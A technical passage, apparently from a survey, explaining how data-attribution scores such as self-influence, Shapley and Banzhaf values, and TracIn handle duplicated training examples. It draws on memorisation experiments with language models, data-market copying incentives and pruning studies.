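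Estimation error can also obscure the low scores of duplicated examples. Feldman and Zhang's error bound allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.035 with 4,000 models, each trained on a random 70% of the data. If training on one copy has the same effect as training on several, each member of a group of four scores at most 0.027, which could easily be noise.

Versions of the method that need less compute have the same difficulty with copies. *TRAP* (2026), which deals with private information in language models, compares only two models trained on a random split of the data. For each example, the difference between the model that saw it and the one that did not is an unbiased but noisy estimate of self-influence at r = 0.5. Ten copies of a text would all go to the same model in only one split out of 512. In the other 511, both models would see the text.

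### Repeated news articles

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test of how self-influence varies with duplication in text. They took about two million documents each from a news corpus, C4 and English Wikipedia. For each corpus, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents. An average document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. They sampled documents almost independently, so a subset could contain some copies of a text without the others.

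Self-influence scores from 192 models ranked examples almost the same way as scores from all 400, with a rank correlation of at least 0.992, though this figure is somewhat too high because the two sets of models overlap.

The highest-scoring documents in the news corpus, at up to about 0.65, were mostly unusual text such as articles in capital letters, tables and multilingual pages. A score of 0.65 means that models trained on a document predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models not trained on it. Reports of specific events often scored in the middle of the range. Two articles about stock options, which shared a template and differed mainly in company names, dates and prices, scored about 0.036 each.

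Zhang and colleagues counted near-duplicates in the news corpus, defined as articles with an edit similarity above 0.7. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million articles had at least one. Among these, self-influence tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), whereas extraction rises with repetition.

Zhang and colleagues intended this drop. They wanted to filter out "common" memorisation of familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates, which earlier studies had removed with improvised rules. Their aim was to find text that a model knows because of one particular document, since that is where rare and possibly private details are. By that standard, a low score for a widely copied text is correct.

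A comparison with deduplicated data fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on C4 after deduplication had removed about 3% of its documents, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. The documents with high scores were mostly unaffected. Many templated pages had also survived deduplication, including placeholder pages for former school pupils that differed only in the names of the person and the school. The four such pages they list scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

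The inclusion rate may be one reason the correlation of −0.39 is only moderate. At r = 0.25, if one copy is enough, each member of a pair keeps 75% of the score it would have alone, and each member of a group of three keeps 56%. Only members of larger groups lose most of their score. If most of the groups were pairs, as they were in C4, duplication would have lowered scores in most groups by only 25%, which would weaken the correlation. The formula also predicts a curve that flattens as copies accumulate, which a linear correlation captures poorly.

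The articles with many near-duplicates may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to duplication. Templated text is easier to predict from other documents, so its score could be low even if every near-duplicate were missing from the training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) found signs of such an effect in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on strings from an artificial language and compared it with a model trained on the same data with every copy of a given string removed.

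Ghosh and colleagues examined three strings. The most frequent one reached a fixed low loss first, after 6 epochs (passes over the training data), compared with 10 and 12 for the others. But it was the last string on which the trained model began to do better than the comparison model. Leftover copies cannot explain this, because the comparison model had seen none. Ghosh and colleagues' explanation is that frequent strings share more of their structure with the rest of the language, so a model can learn to predict them from other strings. Three artificial strings are weak evidence about news articles, but part of the −0.39 could have the same cause.

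### Five versions of the same record

Meeus and colleagues controlled the number of near-duplicates directly. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on questions and answers from the Natural Questions dataset. Their data had 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five. Each group had one original record and four versions in which they replaced one random token of the answer with another random token. They trained 1,000 models, including each of the 1,500 records in each model's training data with probability 0.5. They then computed the influence of every record on every other.

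To measure extraction, they prompted a model with the question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for overlapping word sequences. The averages were:

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Top-1 influence margin | 9.1 | 1.3 |

A BLEU score of 0.070 is close to the 0.062 that Meeus and colleagues give for one question the model had not trained on, so the fivefold difference is partly a comparison with almost no extraction. A score of 0.363 also doesn't mean the model copied text verbatim. In one of their examples, the model reproduced most of a passage on how the Chilean sea bass was named, but got the inventor's name and the date wrong.

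The top-1 influence margin is the largest influence any training record has on a text, divided by the second largest. A unique record normally has far more influence on itself than any other record does, so its margin is high. A record with near-duplicates has a margin close to 1, because the other versions have almost as much influence on it as it has on itself. In the example that Meeus and colleagues plot, the five largest influences came from the record and its four altered versions. The margin separated unique records from those with near-duplicates more clearly than self-influence did.

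They then tried the margin on real images, training 1,000 classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and looking at the images with the lowest margins. In all six cases they show, the other image with the most influence was visibly a near-duplicate. In one case, an image's influence on itself was 0.6680, and its near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681.

This shows that a low margin can indicate near-duplicates, but not how many go undetected. Meeus and colleagues considered only images with above-median self-influence. If one copy is enough to learn an image, each member of a group of ten has a self-influence of about 0.002 at r = 0.5 and would probably fall below the median. The margin also can't be used to count copies, because it is 1 for exact copies whether there are two or twenty. In large groups, all the influences may be so small that their ratio is mostly noise.

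### What the measured drop implies about the copy curve

A record with near-duplicates had 0.495/1.410 = 0.35 times the self-influence of a unique record. The formula for exact copies would give a ratio of 0.5⁴ = 0.06 for five copies at r = 0.5 if one copy were enough. On the ridge curve with a = 1, a unique record scores 0.5 and each of five exact copies scores 0.119 on average, a ratio of 0.24. The measured ratio is higher than both.

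The gap suggests that the model still learned a good deal from the second and later versions. One version was clearly not enough, which agrees with the low BLEU scores of the unique records. In the ridge model, a leverage of about 0.5 instead of 1 would give a ratio of 0.35.

But the versions were not exact copies, which probably explains part of the gap. Exact copies would have equal influence on the text, so apart from noise the margin would be 1. Dividing 0.495 by the measured margin of 1.3 suggests that the second most influential version contributed about 0.38, leaving about 0.11 that came only from the record itself.

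The replaced tokens could explain a difference of this size. A token drawn at random from GPT-Neo's vocabulary of about 50,000 has an average loss of at least 10.8 before the model learns it. In a record of at most 100 tokens, one such token adds at least 0.1 to the average loss per token, and the model cannot learn it from the other versions. The influence shared between versions would then be about 0.38/1.410 = 0.27 of a unique record's score, close to the ridge prediction of 0.24.

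This calculation is rough because it divides averages over many different records. The close match is also partly luck, since the ridge figure is for the model's prediction, while Meeus and colleagues measured loss. For squared error, the same ridge curve gives a ratio of 0.14. The data are good evidence against a curve that is flat after the first copy, but they don't determine the curve's exact shape.

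Both experiments also differ greatly from how developers train large models. Zhang and colleagues trained small models for 60 epochs, though the models began to overfit after about five. Meeus and colleagues took a model already trained on English, made three passes over at most 1,500 short records, and used only one group size and one inclusion rate. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the small scale of such studies to the cost of retraining, and nobody seems to have replicated either experiment on a larger model. The closest later test, Yu and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, did not measure self-influence.

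Some of the missing evidence could be obtained without training more models. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, each model was trained on a random number of a group's five versions. For any one group, about 31 of the 1,000 models were trained on none of the versions, 156 on one, 312 on two, 312 on three, 156 on four and 31 on all five. Averaging the loss on the original record within each of these sets would trace the copy curve from 0 to 5 versions, at least for models trained on half of the other data. The difference between the curve's two ends would be the group effect, which self-influence at a single inclusion rate does not show.

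## Dividing the total effect with Shapley and Banzhaf values

At a fixed inclusion rate, the scores of n copies can add up to more or less than the effect of removing them all. The Shapley share avoids this mismatch. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a rule for dividing what players earn together. With training data, the players are the examples and the earnings are the trained model's performance.

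### Definitions and axioms

Let v(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S of the N training examples, averaged over training runs. If S lacks example i, adding i changes the performance by v(S with i) − v(S). The Shapley share and the Banzhaf value both average this change over all subsets of the other N − 1 examples, but with different weights:

Shapley share of i = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

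Banzhaf value of i = Σ 1/2^(N−1) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of examples in S. The Shapley weights come from adding all N examples to the training set one at a time in random order. The weight on S is the probability that the examples added before i are exactly those in S, so the Shapley share is what i adds on average over all orders. The number of examples added before i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1. The Banzhaf value instead includes each other example independently with probability 1/2, so nearly all the weight falls on subsets with about half the data. Leave-one-out influence puts all its weight on the subset that contains everything except i.

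Four axioms single out the Shapley share, as Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) set out in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the examples sum to the total improvement, v(all data) − v(no data).
- Symmetry: two examples that would add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
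- Linearity: if performance is the sum of two measures, each example's score is the sum of its scores on the two measures.

The Shapley share is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The Banzhaf value satisfies all of them except efficiency. Instead, if two players merge into one, the merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values.

Exact calculation would require training a model on each of the 2^N subsets. Practical methods either sample orders or subsets or, like In-Run Data Shapley, work within a single training run.

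### What each copy receives

Now hold the rest of the training data fixed, so that the only players are the n copies of one text. A subset with k copies has the value g(k). The copies are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares sum to the group effect. Only one division is possible:

Shapley share of each copy = (g(n) − g(0)) / n

Averaging over random orders of the copies gives the same formula. The copy in k-th place adds g(k) − g(k−1), and each copy is equally likely to be in any of the n places, so its share is the average of the n steps on the copy curve. For the text whose completion rate rose from 0.10 to 0.90 with four copies, each copy's share is 0.80/4 = 0.20. Each copy's single-copy effect is 0.02, and its Banzhaf value, which equals its subset-averaged influence at r = 0.5, is 0.17.

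This also makes the shares easy to measure while the other data stay fixed. The group effect is the difference between the results of training with all n copies and with none, and dividing it by n gives each copy's share, so there is no need to sample orderings of the copies.

Each copy's Shapley share depends only on the two ends of the curve, so it is the same whether the first copy was enough or every copy was necessary. If a model needs five copies to learn a text and has exactly five, each copy's share is a fifth of the total effect V, compared with all of V under leave-one-out. Adding a sixth copy lowers each Shapley share to V/6, while each leave-one-out value falls to zero. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) describes the same pattern in payments to data sellers. Leave-one-out pays less than Shapley when the sellers' data are similar, and more when the data sources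 are complementary and a task needs all of them.

The three scores differ most when one copy is enough to teach the text. In a random order, only the copy that comes first adds anything, and each copy has a 1/n chance of being first. The Banzhaf value follows from the earlier formula for random subsets, with r = 0.5, and is 1/2^(n−1). If the text's total effect is 1, the scores are:

| Copies (n) | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Sum of Shapley shares | Sum of Banzhaf values |
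|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.02 |

### Small shares of a large effect

The Shapley share of a copy also shrinks towards zero as n grows, though more slowly than the other scores. If performance cannot exceed 1, no copy's share can exceed 1/n. The sentence about wedding design that occurs 61,036 times in C4 is an extreme case. Even if a model reproduced it perfectly, and only because of those copies, each copy's share would be at most 0.000016. A document that occurs once and raises the probability of some output by 0.0001 would score six times as high.

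The Hubble experiments give a rough estimate of how fast shares fall in practice. For the inserted biographies, the separation score's rise above chance, divided by the number of copies, is 0.038 at both 1 and 4 copies, 0.025 at 16, 0.008 at 64 and 0.002 at 256. A ranking of individual examples would therefore place a biography that the model saw once, and barely memorised, above every copy of a biography that it saw 256 times, because its share is about twenty times larger.

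An auditor who looks only at the highest-scoring examples can miss a heavily repeated text under Shapley as well as under leave-one-out. Adding up the Shapley shares of all the copies recovers the whole group effect, which can't be done with leave-one-out scores of zero. But the auditor has to know which examples are copies first.

Copies of the same text also receive equal scores, which makes a ranked list awkward to read. They fill the top of the list with that text if their score is high enough, but the text does not appear at all if the score is slightly too low.

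### When other data teach the same thing

In a full Shapley or Banzhaf calculation, every training example is a player, so copies of a text may share credit with other data from which the model learns the same thing. The copies still get equal scores, but the sum of their Shapley values may no longer equal the group effect.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market in which buyers pay for more accurate predictions and the market divides the revenue among the sellers whose data it used. In one example, two sellers, A and B, offer identical data. Under leave-one-out, both receive nothing, because either seller's data would be enough. Under Shapley, each receives half. If A then lists a second copy, each of the three identical listings earns a third of the revenue, so A receives 2/3 and B receives 1/3, even though the predictions are no better than before.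 If A made m listings, A would receive m/(m+1) of the revenue.

Han and colleagues proved a general version of this result under two assumptions. Returns diminish, meaning that what a player adds to a set never increases as the set grows. And replicas are worthless, meaning that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains another copy. If one source makes more and more copies of itself, then:

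- its Shapley total never falls, and it approaches the source's stand-alone value, which is what the source would add with no other data present;
- its Banzhaf total stays the same after the first extra copy, then falls towards zero;
- its leave-one-out total drops to zero as soon as there are two copies.

In a random ordering of the data, only the first copy adds anything, so the group's Shapley total is the average value that copy adds. With more copies, the first one tends to come earlier, when less of the other data is present. Under diminishing returns, it then adds more, so the total rises. With a very large number of copies, one of them almost always comes before all the other data and adds its full stand-alone value.

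Han and colleagues illustrate this with three players. One of them, the source, adds 3 on its own, 2 on average when one of the other two players is present, and 1 when both are. Without copying, a random order puts zero, one or two of the others ahead of the source with probability 1/3 each, so its Shapley share is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. With two copies, whichever copy comes first has zero, one or two of the others ahead of it with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the copies' combined Shapley share rises to 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 7/3. The corresponding Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 both before and after the first extra copy is added, so the Banzhaf total stays at 2.

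The same reasoning gives formulas for any number of copies m. The Shapley total is 3 − 2/(m+1) and the Banzhaf total is 4m/2^m.

| Copies of the source (m) | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |

Copying leaves the total value unchanged, so by efficiency every increase in the source's Shapley total reduces the other two players' combined share by the same amount. Here the first extra copy raises the source's total by 1/3, and the second raises it by 1/6. Han and colleagues show that each extra copy always adds less than the one before.

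Han and colleagues also found the exact condition under which a scoring rule of this type does not reward copying. For every size p, copying must not increase the total weight on subsets with p or fewer of the other players. The Shapley weights violate this condition because they shift towards small subsets as copies accumulate. Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley value" that reduces the weight on small subsets but gives up efficiency, meaning it can distribute less than the total.

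### Why sellers would copy

Data costs almost nothing to duplicate, so a market that pays Shapley shares gives every seller a reason to relist its data under new names. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add to Shapley's axioms a requirement that a seller's original and copies together earn no more than the original would have earned alone, apart from a small tolerance.

The Banzhaf value meets this requirement under Han and colleagues' assumptions, but it does not protect the other sellers. With two identical sellers, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If A lists a second copy, A's total stays at 1/2 and B's falls to 1/4, less than the 1/3 B would keep under Shapley. If the market then scales up all payments to distribute the full revenue, A receives 2/3 and B 1/3, as under Shapley. Burnat and Davidson (2026) make the general point in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*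 that rescaling Banzhaf values can turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

Copying by outsiders causes the same problem. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, consider a company that duplicates every dataset in a market and offers the duplicates as its own. By symmetry, the duplicates receive half of the total value, even if they add nothing to the model. If a second company did the same, the original sellers' share would fall to a third.

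Experiments support the prediction that copying data is profitable for a seller under Shapley. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on a forest-cover dataset and two image datasets, with three to five honest sellers and one that copied its data. In every setting, the copying seller's share of the Shapley payments rose as it added copies, but its share of the Banzhaf payments did not. The leave-one-out payments varied with the randomness of training.

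Burnat and Davidson simulated a market in which eight sellers each supplied 60 examples for a simple classifier. When one seller registered under three names and submitted duplicates, its Shapley payment rose to 1.74 times the honest level, while its Banzhaf payment fell to 0.70 times that level. Most of the Shapley gain came from using several names, since splitting the original data among three names without duplicates already raised the payment to 1.60 times the honest level. Splitting can raise the payment because the players in their game are accounts. If the players were individual examples, splitting them among more accounts would leave the seller's total unchanged. Scoring clusters of matching examples instead of accounts lowered the payment for the attack with duplicates to 0.96 times the honest level.

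Another remedy is to charge for each listing. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) require every participant to submit its own prediction task and pay a fee that depends on the task. A seller who enters under several names pays several fees, which offset the extra revenue from doing so. Their proof assumes that each dataset becomes more useful as others join it, which is the opposite of Han and colleagues' assumption.

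A Banzhaf total that falls to zero as copies are added removes a seller's reason to copy, but it is not clearly an advantage for attribution, because the calculation is the same whoever made the copies. If one copy of a news article were enough for the model to learn it, and hundreds of websites had reprinted it, the article's total would also be near zero, even if the model depended on it heavily.

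### When extra copies do add something

The theorem assumes that replicas are worthless. Ohrimenko and colleagues similarly assume that duplicating the training data leaves the model unchanged, and point out that this holds for a classifier that labels each case by its single nearest training example. The assumption does not hold for ridge regression, where going from one copy to ten raised the group effect from 0.50 to 0.91. Burnat and Davidson note that ten copies of an example can shift a trained model if the learner gives that example ten times the weight.

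Han and colleagues tested the assumption experimentally and found that replicas added almost nothing once the honest sellers' data were present. But they measured accuracy on held-out data, which repeating examples may do little to improve. Memorisation, by contrast, kept growing well after the first copy in both Carlini and colleagues' study and the Hubble experiments. The theorem may therefore suit a market that pays for accuracy, but it doesn't describe how a model comes to reproduce a repeated text.

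For the text with four copies, suppose that A and B each supply one copy, and performance is the model's chance of completing the text. The two copies raise that chance from 0.10 to 0.80, so A and B each have a Shapley share of 0.35. If A adds another copy, the chance rises to 0.88. Each of the three copies then has a share of 0.26, so A's total is 0.52. Of the 0.17 that A gains, 0.08 is a real improvement in the model's recall and 0.09 is credit that B loses.

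Under the Banzhaf value, A's total also starts at 0.35 and rises to 0.49. A gains 0.14 from the extra copy, more than the 0.08 the copy added. So the Banzhaf value no longer removes the reward for copying once copies have some value of their own. Only A's leave-one-out total falls, from 0.20 to 0.16.

The totals also need not fall to zero as copies accumulate. Take a logarithmic copy curve, as in Carlini and colleagues' results, on which performance rises by 0.1 each time k + 1 doubles. If the other data stay fixed, the totals for the copy group are:

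| Copies (n) | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The Shapley total keeps growing with the group effect, while the Banzhaf and leave-one-out totals level off at about 0.29 and 0.14. A rising Shapley total can therefore mean that copying has shifted credit to the duplicated text from other data, that the model has memorised the text more thoroughly, or both. Measuring the group effect at each number of copies would help distinguish these explanations, because shifting credit doesn't change the model's performance.

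Han and colleagues show a similar result for slightly altered copies. If each altered version adds at most ε to a set that already contains another version, m such versions earn at most mε more than m exact copies would. The result for exact copies is therefore a good approximation when the alterations are small and the measure is something like held-out accuracy. A near-duplicate with its own names and dates adds more if the measure is whether the model can recall those details.

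Zheng and colleagues question whether copies should get equal shares. In one example, a model trains on a dataset and improves by 5 units, then trains on an identical dataset in a later stage and improves by 1 more. If the later dataset would also have added 5 on its own, Shapley gives each dataset 3. They propose Asymmetric Data Shapley, which averages only over orders consistent with how the model was produced. It assigns 5 to the earlier dataset and 1 to the later one. In the example of the company that duplicates every dataset, the original sellers receive everything if the duplicates add nothing.

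This suits a market with good records of who supplied what and when. It is harder to apply to a web crawl, where an auditor may not know which page is the original. In ordinary training, all copies also enter the same pool of data and are interchangeable to the learning algorithm. Equal shares then describe the copies' effect on the model, even if they are a poor guide to who deserves payment.

### Clusters of interchangeable examples

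Two papers from 2026 take the case where one copy is enough and extend it to whole datasets. In both, the training data fall into clusters, and the model handles a cluster's test cases correctly if the training set includes at least one of the cluster's examples. The examples in a cluster need not be identical.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) shows that if every cluster has at least two members, every example's leave-one-out score is zero. Each example's Shapley share is its cluster's weight (how much the total falls when the whole cluster is left out) divided by the cluster's size. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) derives the same Shapley formula and shows that the Banzhaf value is the cluster's weight divided by 2^(size − 1). The clusters' contributions add up in this model, so one cluster's credit doesn't reduce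 another's.

If all clusters have equal weight, Shapley and Banzhaf rank the examples identically, with members of the largest clusters at the bottom. Brajovic and colleagues call this a cluster-size bias and study its effect on data pruning, which shrinks a training set by deleting its least valuable examples. They illustrate it with eight examples in clusters of three, two, two and one. If each cluster has a weight of 1, the Shapley share of each member is 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, respectively. Deleting examples in order from lowest to highest score removes the whole cluster of three first, so the model starts to fail on that cluster's test cases while five training examples are still left. A better order would keep at least one member of each cluster until only four examples remained.

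The bias depends on how the performance measure weights each cluster. If the weight is proportional to cluster size, as when the test data have the same mix as the training data, every example has the same Shapley share, but Banzhaf values still fall as clusters grow beyond two examples. A repeated text therefore does not necessarily have a low Shapley share per copy when the measure is overall accuracy, because the test data may contain it just as often. When the measure is whether the model can reproduce that one text, the weight does not grow with the number of copies.

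Brajovic and colleagues then pruned a real dataset, CIFAR-10. Deleting the images with the lowest Banzhaf values worked better than deleting images at random until about half were gone. After that, Banzhaf pruning stayed slightly ahead of random deletion with values estimated from 1,000 models, but fell well behind with values estimated from 10,000. If noise in the estimates were the main problem, more models should have helped. The result fits the explanation that the values themselves are a poor guide to which images to keep, and that noise happened to spread the deletions more evenly over the clusters.

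Brajovic and colleagues also tested six datasets of 1,000 training examples each. With only 5% of the data left, Banzhaf pruning gave lower average accuracy than random deletion on four datasets and about the same on the other two. On the pol dataset, accuracy was 0.56 with Banzhaf pruning, 0.67 with random deletion, and 0.75 with their own method, which chooses the retained examples as a set and limits how much credit they can get for helping the same test case. Accuracy dropped severely when they removed that limit but kept the same influence estimates, which suggests that redundancy among the retained examples was a large part of the problem.

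Bai and Zhi approach the same problem by asking which examples to select when only very few can be kept. If all clusters have the same size and weight, every example has the same Shapley share, so picking the top scorers is the same as picking at random. With ten large clusters and ten examples to select, random picking covers about 6.5 clusters on average, while a method that accounts for the examples already chosen covers all ten.

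Their experiments came close to these figures. On synthetic data with ten classes, the ten examples with the highest Shapley shares covered 6.0 classes on average and gave an accuracy of 0.62, about the same as random selection. Choosing examples one at a time, each to add coverage that the earlier ones lacked, reached 9.7 classes and an accuracy of 0.90. Choosing the examples with the highest leave-one-out scores gave an accuracy of only 0.26.

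For real images, Bai and Zhi used exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The ten highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images covered 5.3 of the ten classes and gave an accuracy of 0.43, while ten randomly selected images covered 6.3 classes and gave 0.54. Taking the highest-scoring image from each class instead raised accuracy to 0.68. The scores contained useful information about individual images, but a score computed in advance cannot account for an image losing most of its value once a similar one has been chosen.

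These image classes are much looser groups than copies of a text, and scores can differ between classes for reasons other than size. Bai and Zhi also show that unequal cluster sizes can reverse their result. In one case, nine examples are unique and the other 91 form a single cluster. With equal weights, each unique example has a Shapley share of 1 and each member of the large cluster has 1/91. The nine highest scorers are the unique examples, which cover nine of the ten clusters, while nine random picks would cover about two. The low shares of repeated examples help someone choosing varied training data, but they hinder someone trying to find out why a model can recite a text that occurs 91 times, because every copy of that text ranks at the bottom.

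## Credit accumulated during training

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores compare models trained on different data. TracIn follows a single training run and records which examples were in use each time the model improved. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* contrasts TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and tracks change over time, with earlier methods that define influence through changes to the training set.

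### TracIn as a running account

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. One reason they gave for preferring TracIn to influence functions was that deleting one copy of a duplicated example has almost no effect.

Suppose training uses one example per step. Let w_t be the model's parameters before step t, and ℓ(w, z′) the loss on the text z′ whose learning we want to explain. The ideal credit of a training example z is

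credit of z for z′ = Σ [ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′)], over the steps t that use z

Each step is credited to one example, so the credits of all training examples sum exactly to the total fall in loss on z′. Some credits are negative, because training on one text can make another harder to predict.

Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the exact improvement from a batch among its members. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use an approximation. If a step is small, the change in loss is roughly the gradient of the loss multiplied by the change in parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the parameters by −η_t∇ℓ(w_t, z), where η_t is the learning rate, which gives

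TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z′)·∇ℓ(w_t, z), over the steps t that use z

The dot product is large when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on z′. In a batch of b examples, each example's credit is its own term divided by b. The credits now sum only roughly to the total change. On a small network trained to read handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual changes at each step.

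### Five visits to the same text

Take a text with five copies, and suppose that no other training data affects the model's prediction on it. The gap between prediction and target starts at 1, and each visit to a copy closes 30% of what remains. If we measure improvement by the prediction, the credits are:

| Visit | Gap before the visit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
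| 3 | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.072 |
| Total | | 0.832 |

Training on k copies brings the prediction to g(k) = 1 − 0.7ᵏ, so the kth of the five copies, in training order, receives a credit of g(k) − g(k−1). Removing any one copy leaves four to train on and lowers the final prediction by 0.072, whichever copy is removed. Dividing the total equally would give each copy 0.832/5 = 0.166.

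The copy that happened to come first therefore gets more than four times the credit of the last, although neither is more necessary. Averaging the credits over many runs with different orders would give each copy 0.166, its Shapley share.

The imbalance is larger if we measure improvement by the loss, as TracIn does. If the loss is half the squared gap, the first visit lowers it by 0.255 and the fifth by 0.015, a ratio of 17. TracIn's approximation also overestimates the improvement when steps are this large. It gives the five copies a combined credit of 0.572, but the loss falls by only 0.486.

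Training for several epochs can even out the credits if the model learns less from each visit to a copy. Suppose ten epochs together close the same 0.832 of the gap, with each visit closing about 3.5% of what remains. If the order is the same in every epoch, the first copy's credit is 0.178 and the last copy's is 0.155. Reshuffling between epochs brings them closer still. But if each visit still closes 30% of the remaining gap, extra epochs do little to even out the credits, because most of the credit comes from the first epoch and only 0.168 of the gap is left for all the later ones.

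Full-batch training removes the imbalance. Each step computes the gradients of all five copies at the same parameters, so the gradients are identical and each copy gets a fifth of the group's credit.

The practical version of TracIn also gives copies equal scores, for a different reason. Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues compute the gradients of all examples at a few saved checkpoints and add up the dot products, weighted by the learning rate. This ignores the order of examples within an epoch, which they consider an improvement in some sense, since another run would have a different order.

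How closely the scores add up depends on the checkpoints. With one checkpoint after each of the ten epochs, each copy in the example gets 0.149 on the prediction scale, for a total of 0.747 instead of 0.832. With a single pass of 30% visits and only the final checkpoint, each gets 0.050, for a total of 0.252. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients are tiny after training converges.

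### Two copies in the same batch

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to divide the credit accumulated during training. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a game whose players are the examples in the batch. A subset's value is the improvement the step would have made using only that subset's gradients. The method computes each example's Shapley share at every step and adds up those shares over the run.

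Enumerating all the subsets of a batch would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate the change in loss. With a first-order approximation, each example's gradient contributes separately, and its Shapley share is exactly its TracIn term. A second-order approximation adds an interaction with the rest of the batch:

credit of z at step t = η ∇ℓ(w_t, z′)·∇ℓ(w_t, z) − (η²/2) ∇ℓ(w_t, z)·H Σ ∇ℓ(w_t, zⱼ)

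H is the curvature of the loss on z′, and the sum runs over the whole batch, including z. If the batch contains examples similar to z, the subtracted term is usually larger, so z gets less credit.

In the example above, suppose two copies are both in the first batch and the update adds their gradients. Each copy moves the prediction 30% of the way to the target, so together they close 60% of the gap, and the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.08.

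| Copies in the batch | First-order credit, each | Second-order credit, each | Second-order total | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

Each copy's first-order credit is the same whether or not the other copy is present, and the two credits add up to more than the joint improvement. The second-order term lowers both credits equally, and their sum then matches the joint improvement exactly because the loss here is quadratic. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues report relative errors of generally under 10% for the first-order approximation and under 4% for the second-order one.

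"Data Shapley in One Training Run" describes the interaction term as spreading value among similar examples in the training set, but the term covers only examples in the same batch. In a shuffled corpus of 10 million sequences with batches of 1,000, two copies share a batch about once in 10,000 epochs. Copies in separate batches affect each other's credit only because the earlier visit has changed the model, as in the five-visit example. So In-Run Data Shapley gives copies equal scores when they share a batch, but it doesn't generally give copies equal scores over a whole run.

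The main experiment on similar text used GPT-2 small, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Wang and colleagues picked a training text, had GPT-4 rewrite it to varying degrees, and ranked about 320,000 training texts by their credit for each rewrite. The average ranks of the original were:

| Test text | BM25 (word matching) | Influence function | First-order | Second-order |
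|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical, or lightly reworded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavily reworded | 1.6 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 32 |
| New text on a similar topic | 20,917 | 292 | 145.6 | 141.6 |

In the last row, one original was a Wikipedia passage about a musician and the test text was a story about a violinist who takes up jazz. The original still ranked in the top 0.05% under In-Run Data Shapley. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data can contribute substantially to text that does not resemble it, and that its owners should be paid accordingly.

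The ranks show that the method finds related text without relying on shared words. They are weak evidence of how much a text contributed, since the text ranked 146th of 320,000 could have very little credit. They also do not show how the method divides credit among repeats, because the rewrites were test texts and were not added to the training data. The first- and second-order ranks are nearly identical, as expected if similar texts seldom shared a batch.

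### Following training to estimate a removal

Other methods also follow the training run, but they estimate what would happen without an example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces this line of work to Hara and colleagues, who asked what would change if one particular training step had not used an example. This approach scores each occurrence of an example separately, so two identical copies can have different scores.

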